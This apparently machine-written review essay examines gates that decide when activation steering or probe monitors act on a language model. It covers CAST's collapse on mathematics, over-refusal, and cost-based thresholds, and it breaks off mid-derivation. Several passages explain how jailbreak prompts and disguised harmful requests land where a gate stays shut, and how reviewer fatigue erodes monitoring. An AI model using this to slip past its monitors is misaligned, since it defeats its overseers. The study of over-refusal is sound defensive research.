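# When an internal safety intervention should abstain: calibrating the gates on steering and monitoring

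## What a gate on a safety intervention does

An internal safety intervention changes or halts a language model's output based on a signal read from inside the model or from a monitor that tracks it as it runs. Developers use these interventions to make a model refuse requests for malware, for example, or to suppress abusive text, without retraining it. Most of what a deployed model receives needs no intervention, and an intervention that acts on everything makes ordinary answers worse. It therefore needs a gate, which is a rule that determines whether the intervention acts or abstains on each input or piece of output. When the intervention abstains, the output is exactly what it would have been without it.

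### Reading and altering a model from inside

A language model works on tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable Meta model used throughout this literature, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. These numbers carry a good deal of information about the subject of the text and what the model will write next. Anyone who runs the model can read and change them.

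Changing them to alter behaviour is called steering. The usual form adds a fixed vector at one or more layers:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and λ is the strength of the push. To find v, researchers run the model on contrasting examples, such as replies that open with a refusal and replies that open with compliance, and take the direction that separates the two sets of activations. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), v has length one, so λ alone sets the size of the push. Other papers do not rescale v, so their values of λ are not comparable. If λ is too small, the push has little effect, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

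The standard tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic arrangement at Google DeepMind. The probe runs on the prompt's activations, and if its score is above a threshold τ, the system triggers a mitigation instead of simply continuing with the answer. The paper's findings informed probes that now protect user-facing versions of Gemini. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also uses a simple linear probe as its first stage.

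A monitor watches a run and can raise an alarm, halt the run or pass it to a further check. It may be a probe or a separate language model that reads the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and scores every token, and an alert can trigger steering towards a safe response. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. Both thresholds were chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Detection rates mean little without such a limit, since a monitor that flags everything detects 100% of harmful passages.

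### A score, a threshold and four outcomes

In its simplest form a gate consists of a score s(x), computed from the input x, and a threshold τ:

g(x) = 1 if s(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

h′ = h + g(x)λv

When g(x) is 1 the gate is open and the model gets the full push. When it is 0 the second line reduces to h′ = h. The same rule serves for an intervention that halts the output or swaps in a stock reply. Whether the gate was right depends on what the model would have written without help:

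| | Unmodified output would be harmful | Unmodified output would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate open** | Correct action | False intervention |
| **Gate shut** | Missed intervention | Correct abstention |

The columns refer to the model's output, although most experiments label the prompt. A well-trained model already refuses many harmful prompts, so opening the gate on one of those is strictly a false intervention, though few people would object to it. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt labels to define a gate's precision as the fraction of inputs triggering steering that are truly harmful, and its recall as the fraction of harmful inputs that trigger steering.

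Moving τ usually reduces errors of one kind but increases errors of the other. Kwon and colleagues tried a gate on Qwen2.5-7B that read a single layer and had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.394. It missed nothing because it opened on practically every input. Another gate, which averaged the same signal over all layers, had a recall of 0.806 and a precision of 0.989.

### Conditional Activation Steering

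The best-known gate on steering is Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues, working largely at IBM Research, introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They started from the problem that a refusal vector, added unconditionally, makes a model refuse nearly everything. CAST keeps that vector, which they call the behaviour vector, and adds a condition vector used only to control the gate.

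The behaviour vector comes from 10,000 contrasting pairs, made by attaching 100 typical openings of refusing or complying replies to each of 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. At each layer, the vector is the direction of greatest variation in the centred activations over those openings. The condition vector comes from the same procedure applied to prompts alone. It contrasts 4,050 machine-generated harmful prompts, 90 for each of the 45 harm categories in the Sorry-Bench benchmark, with 4,050 randomly drawn Alpaca instructions.

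At run time, CAST projects the prompt's activation h onto the condition vector c, which isolates the part of h lying along c, and computes the cosine similarity between h and that part. This equals the absolute cosine of the angle between h and c, so it depends on their directions and not their sizes. In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply a tanh function to the projection to make the behaviour more predictable. CAST runs this test once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt passes, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later step of the reply. If it fails, the model generates the whole reply without steering, whatever it writes.

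Three settings remain open: which layer to test, where to put the threshold θ, and whether the gate should open above it or below it. The last may sound odd, but harmful prompts do not reliably lie closer to the "harmful" vector. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate opens when the similarity at layer 7 is *smaller* than 0.048. In Zephyr Beta it opens when the similarity at layer 2 is larger than 0.558. Lee and colleagues settle all three by grid search, trying the combinations on the training prompts and keeping the one with the highest F1 score. In the terms used above,

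F1 = 2A / (2A + F + M)

where A counts correct actions, F false interventions and M missed ones, with the prompt's label standing in for the harmfulness of the output. They report confining the search to the first half of the layers, although the setting they list for Danube 3, layer 15 of 24, falls outside it.

They then tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 new harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with the gate.

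| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Always on | Gated | Harmless: unsteered | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
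| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

On these prompts, the gate prevents most of the unwanted refusals and keeps most of the wanted ones. With the vector always on, Hermes 2 Pro refuses 91.8% of harmless requests, which makes it useless as an assistant. The gate lowers that rate to 2.4%, but it also lowers refusals of harmful requests from 98.0% to 83.3%. That drop is 66 of 450 prompts, and on most of them the gate wrongly stayed shut. Zephyr Beta does worst on harmless prompts, where its refusals rise from 1 in 500 to 34 in 500.

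These refusal rates measure the gate only indirectly. Danube 3 refuses just 77.1% of harmful prompts even with the vector always on, so much of its shortfall comes from the behaviour vector. Qwen 1.5 32B refuses more harmful prompts with the gate than without it. A gate can only withhold the vector, so unless the difference is sampling noise, the vector must have turned some refusals into replies that were not counted as refusals. Lee and colleagues also counted refusals loosely, scoring a reply as a refusal if a classifier flagged it or if it contained any of a list of words that includes "harm", "illegal" and "violence". A compliant answer to a harmful request could easily contain one of those words, which would inflate the refusal rates on harmful prompts.

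### Scaling the push instead of switching it

CAST's gate is all or nothing, for a whole reply. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), from Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, lets the gate take any value between 0 and 1, separately for each token and each layer. It mixes the original activation with the steered one in proportion to that value, and for an added vector the mixture reduces to a familiar shape:

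(1 − g)h + g(h + λv) = h + gλv

The value g comes from a logistic classifier at each layer. Its developers report that its confidence is well calibrated on held-out toxic text. In their main experiment, they trained it on only 32 toxic sentences (the source set) and 32 non-toxic sentences that steering should leave alone (the control set). Another 32 non-toxic sentences (the target set) help determine the push but not the gate. Because individual tokens had no labels, the classifier learns from the average activation of each sentence and is then applied token by token.

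Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods at settings that kept general ability nearly intact, with at most a 5% rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, and at most a 3% drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Gemma 2 2B had a toxicity score of 18.5% unmodified, 14.1% with CAST and 3.5% with DSAS added to a plain steering vector. On Qwen 2.5 7B the scores were close, at 11.1% for CAST and 9.8% for DSAS, and DSAS combined with either of two other steering methods did worse than CAST. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the gate from that of the steering method. Comparing the same steering vector with and without the gate does. On Qwen 2.5 7B the plain vector alone reached 14.2%, so the gate accounts for the improvement to 9.8%.

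A logistic score never reaches zero, so this kind of gate never fully abstains. The output may still be unchanged, but nothing guarantees it, and the four outcomes apply only after someone picks a value of g below which the push counts as negligible. If the classifier learns nothing, its values stay near 0.5 and every token gets about half the push. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues count this fallback to ordinary steering as an advantage, but it is a drawback for an operator who wants the intervention to abstain when in doubt. Their partial remedy is to skip any layer whose classifier falls below a chosen accuracy, though they left this option off in the toxicity experiments because it didn't improve results there.

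Halving the steering strength may not halve the effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a model for four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt built the vector to do this, and an ordinary refusal vector may well behave better. Still, anyone who uses a continuous gate should test intermediate strengths as well as the two extremes.

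### When the gate abstains and when the model declines

In research on language models, "abstain" can also mean that the model declines to answer, which is close to the opposite of its meaning here. CAST's gate makes the model decline when it opens and leaves it free to answer when it abstains. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for declining: answering would be unsafe, or the model cannot answer reliably. The two are linked, since steering three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters against the "cannot answer" direction, extracted entirely from harmless questions, led them to answer between 72% and 100% of harmful prompts. Conformal methods, which use labelled examples to set a threshold with a proven bound on errors, have been used for the model's kind of abstention, to decide when it should say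 "I don't know", as in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) and *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026).

### A threshold without a guarantee

CAST's threshold has no such bound. The grid search picks the setting with the highest F1 on about 8,100 prompts, the same ones used to compute the condition vector. Half of them were harmful, a much larger share than in almost any deployment, and F1 weights false and missed interventions equally. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same two sources. Hermes 2 Pro refused 2.4% of the harmless ones, but these were all Alpaca instructions, so how well that rate generalizes to other harmless requests is unknown.

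Later tests suggest that it does not extend very far. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 harmful prompts that each model had answered, and wrote ten harmless neighbours for each prompt that shared either its structure or its alarming words. Llama 3.1 8B responded to 97.1% of these neighbours without refusing when unsteered, but to 70.8% with CAST, while its MMLU score changed by 0.07 points. The response rate fell from 98.8% to 76.8% for Gemma 3 4B, and from 99.2% to 91.4% for Mistral 7B. *AlphaSteer* (2025) and Kwon and colleagues both found that even mathematics questions, which do not look suspicious, can fall on the wrong side of CAST's threshold.

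Lee and colleagues note that changing θ loosens or tightens the gate, and say they did not explore this further. If an operator can tolerate the gate opening on at most one harmless request in a hundred, the grid search provides neither a threshold that meets that limit nor a way to check whether the current threshold does.

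## What happens when the gate opens on the wrong input

Lee and colleagues counted CAST's false interventions on everyday instructions, but people also use deployed models for mathematics, code and much else. Kwon and colleagues tested CAST on mathematics. They ran its grid search for Llama 3.1 8B, which picked layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25, and then applied the resulting gate to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and the 500 competition problems in MATH500. Many of these problems fell on the side of the threshold meant for harmful prompts.

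As a result, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K with CAST fell from 74.6% to 0.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 82.9% to 1.1%. The table gives the full comparison, which includes two other selective methods. AdaSteer varies the steering strength according to how harmful the prompt appears in the model's activations and how close the model is to refusing it. SafeSwitch opens its gate when a trained probe predicts unsafe behaviour. ALTSTEER, Kwon and colleagues' own method, opens its gate when the prompt's activations, averaged over all layers, point towards refusal. It then steers towards a refusal at first and gradually shifts towards a safe alternative.

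| Model and method | XSTest (% answered) | AlpacaEval (% wins) | MATH500 (% correct) | GSM8K (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 93.6 | 50.0 | 31.8 | 74.6 |
| with CAST | 87.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| with AdaSteer | 94.4 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 71.8 |
| with SafeSwitch | 78.8 | 48.0 | 34.8 | 73.8 |
| with ALTSTEER | 93.6 | 50.0 | 32.2 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 96.8 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 82.9 |
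| with CAST | 93.2 | 47.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| with AdaSteer | 90.4 | 48.4 | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| with SafeSwitch | 74.4 | 48.5 | 43.6 | 82.1 |
| with ALTSTEER | 95.2 | 51.1 | 48.0 | 83.2 |

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing time at an airport. AlpacaEval covers general instructions, and a score of 50 means a judge prefers the steered replies as often as the unsteered ones.

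The accuracy figures put a floor under the false intervention rate. Kwon and colleagues generated replies deterministically, so whenever CAST's gate stayed shut the model wrote exactly what it would have written anyway. Any problem that the model could solve and that the gate left alone must still count as solved. If a is the accuracy without steering and b the accuracy with the gate, then among the problems the model could solve, the gate wrongly opened on a share of at least

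1 − b/a

For Llama on GSM8K, this floor is 1 − 0.4/74.6, or 99.5%, and for Qwen it is 98.7%. On MATH500, the floors are 95.6% for Llama and 93.6% for Qwen. Yet with CAST, none of Lee and colleagues' seven models refused more than 6.8% of harmless Alpaca instructions. An average over mixed traffic can hide such a failure. If 2% of an operator's requests were mathematics problems, this gate would add only about two percentage points to the overall false intervention rate while making the model useless for mathematics.

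The problem also barely shows up on XSTest, a standard test for over-refusal, where CAST lowers Llama's score by six points. SafeSwitch shows the opposite pattern. It hardly affects mathematics but lowers Llama's XSTest score from 93.6% to 78.8%, a net loss of 37 proper answers across the 250 prompts. An operator who ran only one of these tests would choose the wrong method for users whose requests resemble the other test.

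### A refusal in place of an answer

Accuracy falls so far because, once the gate opens, the refusal vector pushes the reply towards "I can't help with that". A reply that says only that scores zero, even if the model could easily have solved the problem. CAST keeps applying the vector until the reply ends, so the model has little chance to recover from a bad opening. The vector also holds no information about the problem, so it can't improve a mediocre solution.

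How completely the refusal replaces the answer depends on the vector and the model. *AlphaSteer* includes results for a refusal vector applied to every prompt, with no gate. With that vector, Llama 3.1 8B answered just 4.0% of the XSTest prompts but still solved 65% of its GSM8K problems, against 81% unsteered. Qwen2.5-7B answered 71.6% of XSTest but solved only 1% of GSM8K. In the same comparison, CAST scored 0% on both mathematics tests, on these two models and on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, then, a method with a gate did more damage to mathematics than a different vector that was always on. The total harm from false interventions depends on how much each one damages the answer as well as how often they happen.

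Many steering papers use MMLU to show that steering did no damage, but it is a poor test of what happens when a gate opens on the wrong input. When Canesse and colleagues applied an always-on refusal vector to Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 47.8%, while its MMLU score fell by 6.2 points. MMLU is multiple choice, and a model can probably still pick a letter when it would refuse to write three paragraphs. CAST's negligible loss on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that its gate stayed shut.

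CAST's errors on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones differed by model. On Llama, it wrongly intervened on more of the requests that shared a harmful request's structure, and on Gemma 3 4B, on more of those that shared its alarming words. Mathematics problems don't obviously resemble requests for malware in either way, so an operator who tested only the inputs they expected to trigger false interventions could easily have missed the mathematics problems.

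### Baselines run by competitors

Kwon and colleagues proposed a rival to CAST, and so did *AlphaSteer*, so neither team had much reason to look for the setting that would show CAST at its best. Two teams saw the same collapse, which makes a simple mistake less likely, but both were running somebody else's method. Adding a few hundred mathematics problems to the harmless examples in the grid search would probably have ruled out the settings that led to the collapse, if a better one existed.

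AlphaSteer's results depend heavily on who tests it. In tests by AlphaSteer's developers, Qwen2.5-7B solved 95% of GSM8K with steering and 96% without. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, who were promoting DSAS, found that AlphaSteer degraded performance and did worst on Qwen2.5-7B. Canesse and colleagues had no steering method of their own in the comparison and tuned all the methods under one validation protocol. In their tests, AlphaSteer lowered the MMLU scores of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B by about ten points each, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 73.8% of its harmless neighbours with AlphaSteer, only slightly more than with CAST.

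Kwon and colleagues report some losses for ALTSTEER too, on models outside their main comparison. Mistral 7B's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 9.8% to 7.4%, and its XSTest score fell from 99.2% to 95.6%. Qwen2.5-14B lost three points on MATH500. These losses are small beside CAST's collapse, which is too large to blame on careless tuning of the steering alone, since CAST's gate opened at least 99.5% of the time. The results suggest that CAST's grid search can produce a gate that opens on nearly all mathematics, but nobody has shown that every CAST gate must do so.

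### Harmful prompts that the gate leaves alone

Kwon and colleagues ran the same test on a second signal, Latent Guard, and found the opposite fault. Latent Guard compares a prompt's activation with two prototypes, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless ones. They built the prototypes from MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful instructions, and from Alpaca. When they tried the signal on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two other collections of harmful requests, many of the prompts fell outside the steering region. They show this in a plot of overlapping distributions but don't give a rate.

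When the gate fails to open on a harmful prompt, the model still has whatever defences it learned in training, and these often work well on plainly worded requests. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.5% of AdvBench prompts and 93.0% of JailbreakBench prompts. CAST raised those figures to 97.9% and 100%. Across the 1,345 prompts in the four harmful test sets that Kwon and colleagues used, CAST added about 84 refusals, but on MATH500 alone it reduced the number of correct answers by 152.

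The balance changes when someone is trying to get past the model's training. *AlphaSteer* tests seven kinds of attack, each built on 100 harmful questions. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B withstood 48.0% of the attacks on average, Gemma 2 9B 24.7% and Qwen2.5-7B 20.6%. If the gate stays shut on such prompts, more than three-quarters of the attacks succeed against Gemma and Qwen.

CAST seems to have made both errors at once. Qwen2.5-7B withstood 25% of one kind of attack both with and without CAST, which suggests that the gate hardly opened. AlphaSteer's always-on refusal vector raised that figure to 100%. The vectors differ, so a weak push could explain part of the gap, but CAST's push was strong enough to wipe out the same model's performance on mathematics. Moving the threshold would not fix both errors, because sparing mathematics requires a higher threshold and catching the attacks requires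 a lower one. When harmless prompts score as more harmful than harmful ones, the signal has to be fixed instead.

### Gates that never quite shut

A continuous gate applies a small push to almost every input, instead of occasionally opening on the wrong one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this push in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*. They steer models towards correct reasoning in mathematics, so their harmless case is a chain of reasoning already heading for the right answer. To label a point in the reasoning, they sampled ten continuations from it. They counted the point as correct if all ten reached the right answer and as faulty if all ten failed, and they discarded points with mixed results.

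The usual steering vector is the difference between the average activations of two groups, such as faulty and correct reasoning. The strength of the push depends on how far an activation lies along that vector, and the two groups overlap along it. When Wang and colleagues scaled the average push on faulty reasoning to 1, correct reasoning still received a push of 0.394.

Their own results do not support their conclusion that steering of this kind does more harm than good because the damage to correct reasoning outweighs the repairs. In one test they put the ordinary difference vector back into their method, DynaSteer, and ran it on Qwen3-1.7B. This variant scored 81.5% on GSM8K, compared with 82.9% for the full method and 79.6% for the unsteered model. It also beat the unsteered model on the other four tests of mathematics and coding. The variant did keep the rest of DynaSteer, including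 a hard gate that opens only on sentences where the model is uncertain. But removing that gate from the full method changed the scores little, apparently because steering a confident sentence rarely alters it.

DynaSteer reduces the leak by choosing a different direction. It divides out the variation within each group, so that the axis separates correct from faulty reasoning more cleanly, and it sets the gate from an activation's position p on that axis:

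g = tanh(max(0, (μ − p)/σ))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p for correct reasoning. An activation with p at or above the mean gets no push, which is an improvement on a logistic gate. But some correct reasoning always falls below the mean. If the values follow a bell curve, half of them do, and by this formula correct reasoning receives about 0.28 of the maximum push on average.

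AlphaSteer tries to prevent the leak by replacing the fixed vector with a matrix Δ, so that the push on an activation h is λΔh. It constrains Δh to be zero on a large sample of harmless prompts and fits Δ so that Δh is close to the refusal vector on harmful ones. Harmless activations rarely leave any direction completely unused, so in practice the method treats the least used directions as if they were empty. The push on a harmless prompt is therefore small but not zero. The constraint also covers only the kinds of harmless prompt in the sample. Either limitation could explain the ten-point drop in MMLU that Canesse and colleagues measured on two models.

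AdaSteer is the most worrying example because its steering is supposed to fade out on harmless prompts, yet its effect on them varies widely between models of similar size. In Kwon and colleagues' table, it barely lowers Llama's performance on mathematics but takes Qwen2.5-7B from 82.9% to 7.4% on GSM8K. The table doesn't show whether the gate value was too high or the vector was too strong.

Opening the gate on the wrong input is therefore about as harmful as the steering it lets through. A vector that encourages correct reasoning leaves the model working on the problem, and applying it at 0.394 of full strength did no visible net harm. We shouldn't expect the same of a refusal vector at that strength.

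### Problems that the model gave up on

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, measured how steering without a gate affects a model's answers to problems it could have solved. They wanted language models to call a mathematics problem unsolvable when it has no answer, instead of inventing one, as models often do. They trained one probe for whether the problem is unsolvable and another for whether the model treats it as unsolvable, then steered along either probe's direction or along the two combined.

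Without steering, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrongly gave up on about 1% of 280 solvable problems. Stronger steering raised that share to between 60% and 80% for the second direction and for the combination. The vector worked as designed, but on problems the model should have kept trying to solve.

They then added a gate that opens at a token only if the first probe's estimated probability that the problem is unsolvable is above 0.5. They report that this drastically cut false positives while still recovering many of the unsolvable problems, though they don't give a percentage. The larger Qwen3-30B-Instruct behaved the same way, and the gate brought its rate of wrongly abandoned problems back to a low level.

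The gate relied on a mediocre probe. On the smaller model, the probe ranked a token from an unsolvable problem above one from a solvable problem 79.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 81% of its training data came from unsolvable problems, which biased its probabilities so that a threshold of 0.5 favoured opening the gate. An operator whose users mostly submit solvable problems would want a higher threshold, or a probe trained on a more realistic mixture.

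On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, Xiros and colleagues found that steering had no effect on the output, with or without the gate. It moved the activations along the intended directions, but the models gave up no more often than before. False interventions were harmless there only because the steering had no effect even when it was correctly applied. An evaluation that used only solvable problems would have missed this and given the steering a perfect score.

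### Making a model refuse less

The refusal vectors discussed so far all add refusals. A developer whose model refuses too much may want to steer it towards compliance instead, and then the serious mistake is to steer on a request that the model was right to refuse. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five such methods on four models. None of the methods used a gate to select which prompts to steer.

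Each method was tested at three levels to see whether it affected only what it was meant to affect. The first was general ability, measured by fluency, MMLU and GSM8K. The second was whether the model still refused plainly harmful requests. The third was whether it still refused such requests when they came inside an attack, tested on 2,500 combinations of 25 attack prompts and 100 harmful requests. The second test was fair to the methods because their training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals.

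The steering passed the first two levels with few exceptions. The five methods made the models answer more of the harmless prompts they had been refusing, though one method failed on some models. The models mostly kept their general ability. The table shows safety scores on harmful requests and the range of changes across the five methods. A score of 1 means a separate safety model found no harmful replies.

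| Model | Plain requests: unsteered | Change with steering | Under attack: unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

The score under attack fell in all twenty combinations of model and method. The method designed to preserve genuine refusals only made the drop smaller. On Llama 3.1 8B, it left the score for plain requests at 0.94, so a developer who tested only those requests would have shipped it, but the score under attack fell from 0.55 to 0.30.

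Goyal and Daumé looked for the reason in Qwen2.5-7B's activations and found that a harmful request hidden inside an attack has an activation close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region will also make it more willing to answer the disguised one. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which steering for a harmless purpose moved the activations of harmful prompts towards the harmless region and shrank the margin that had kept the model refusing.

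Neither result gives much reason to expect that adding a gate would fix this. To avoid steering on disguised harmful requests, the gate would have to distinguish them from harmless ones, and the two would still overlap if the gate read the same activations. Goyal and Daumé suggest tuning the steering on attack prompts but doubt that the benefit would carry over to new attacks. At the least, a developer who steers towards compliance has to test refusals under attack separately, because a good score on plain requests did not predict them.

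### When a monitor raises a false alarm

A monitor that wrongly halts a run does damage even if it doesn't change any activations. For example, if an agent is stopped while moving customer records between two databases, someone has to find out which records it had moved. Restarting may not help, because a probe gives the same activations the same score, so a second attempt at the same task is likely to trigger the same alarm at the same point. If the alarm triggers steering instead of a halt, as it can on Beam, the user gets a refusal or a safe stock reply in place of the work, as with a badly placed CAST gate.

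Passing the alarm to a person avoids the interruption and costs that person's time. How much time depends mainly on how rare real misuse is. If a share π of conversations is harmful, the monitor catches a share r of those, and it flags a share f of the harmless ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The Beam probe detects 93.1% of harmful conversations with a 5% limit on flagged harmless ones. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, then at that limit the monitor raises about 93 real alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 conversations, so roughly one alarm in 55 is real. At five minutes each, reviewing the alarms takes 424 hours, of which fewer than eight are spent on real cases.

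Detection then also depends on how carefully reviewers check the alarms. People who have dismissed fifty alarms in a row have good reason to expect the next one to be false, so they will read it less closely. If they wrongly dismiss three in ten real alarms, the system catches 65% of harmful conversations, even though the monitor flags 93%. Monitor benchmarks miss this loss because they score the alarms but not the reviewers' decisions. Lowering the threshold to catch more misuse can therefore reduce the amount caught, if the extra false alarms lead reviewers to dismiss more real ones.

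False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work by Campbell and colleagues, who found that excessive refusal after safety training was worst in critical defensive work such as hardening systems and analysing malware. That finding concerns the models' own refusals, but a monitor for cyber misuse processes much the same text, and a defender's questions about malware can look very like an attacker's. A monitor that flags only 5% of harmless conversations overall could still flag most of the harmless conversations from a security team.

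## Choosing between acting, abstaining and passing the case on

Moving a threshold trades false interventions for missed ones, so a developer needs a way to decide how many false interventions to accept in order to avoid one missed intervention. Since the 1950s, pattern recognition researchers have studied the related problem of when a classifier should decline to give a label. Much of what they found applies to safety gates, although abstaining has a different effect there.

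### Classifiers that may reject a case

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, gave the standard rule. Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a right one costs nothing and rejecting a case costs c. If the likeliest label has probability q, giving that label costs 1 − q on average, so rejecting is cheaper whenever 1 − q is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the version for two classes, where p is the probability of the positive class:

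- label the case positive if p > 1 − c
- reject it if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c
- label it negative if p < c

With c = 0.2, the classifier gives a label only if one class has a probability above 0.8. It makes the same decision whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A score can therefore be quite wrong at the extremes and still lead to the right decision, but errors near a boundary can put cases on the wrong side of it.

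El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, supplied the name "selective classification" and a way to describe such systems without costs. They pair a classifier with a rule a(x), which is 1 if the system accepts the input x and labels it, and 0 if it rejects x. Two averages over all inputs then describe the system:

accepted share = E[a(x)]

error rate among accepted cases = E[ℓ(x)a(x)] / E[a(x)]

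Here ℓ(x) is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the accepted share "coverage", a word that has another meaning in conformal prediction. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against the accepted share. On a good curve, rejecting a few cases removes a large part of the errors.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for linear classifiers, which include most probes, any method that guarantees zero errors must reject every input under some data distributions. This holds even if a perfect linear classifier exists, because a finite sample does not identify it.

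In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to image classifiers. They avoided Chow's costs because these are often hard to state, as with the cost of disengaging a car's autopilot. Their method instead takes a target error rate and looks for the threshold that accepts the most cases while meeting it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse problem of minimising the error rate for a fixed share of accepted cases.

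Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was right on 93.5% of all images. They ranked images by the classifier's highest output probability and set the acceptance threshold using about 5,000 labelled examples. For a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of new images and mislabelled 0.92% of those. For a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and mislabelled 4.9%. Each bound on the true error rate holds with 99.9% probability.

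### Abstaining lets the output through

Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a car that alerts its human driver to take over when it rejects a situation, but the mathematics leaves the driver out. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, note that selective classification assumes there is no downstream expert. This omission is harmless as long as someone competent receives the rejected cases.

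When a safety gate abstains, nobody else receives the case, and the user gets the model's output whether or not it is harmful. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as labelling the output harmless, so a gate with one threshold is an ordinary two-class classifier with no reject option. "When in doubt, abstain" is cautious advice for the image classifier, but for the gate it means releasing every doubtful output.

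A developer who uses the risk–coverage curve without allowing for this will make the gate look better than it is. If we count the inputs on which the gate opens as accepted, Kwon and colleagues' all-layer gate on Qwen2.5-7B has an error rate of only 1.1%. But the gate also left 19.4% of harmful prompts unsteered, and the curve doesn't count these as errors. If we instead count the abstentions as accepted, the curve leaves out the harmless prompts that the gate steers. A gate that opens on almost every input would then score well because it lets very little harm through.

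### A threshold from two costs

To weigh the two errors, we can go back to costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle, which is to choose whichever decision has the lowest expected cost given the probabilities. Let p be the probability that the unmodified output would be harmful, M the cost of the harm and F the cost of a false intervention. Assume for now that acting always prevents the harm. Then abstaining costs pM on average and acting costs (1 − p)F, so acting is cheaper when

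pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M)

If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false intervention, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the gate should open even on an output that is 98% likely to be acceptable. Conversely, a threshold t on a well-calibrated probability implies M/F = (1 − t)/t. The threshold of 0.5 that Xiros and colleagues used for unsolvable mathematics problems is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

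Acting doesn't always prevent the harm. If it succeeds with probability e, it saves only eM on a harmful case, and the threshold rises to

p > F/(F + eM)

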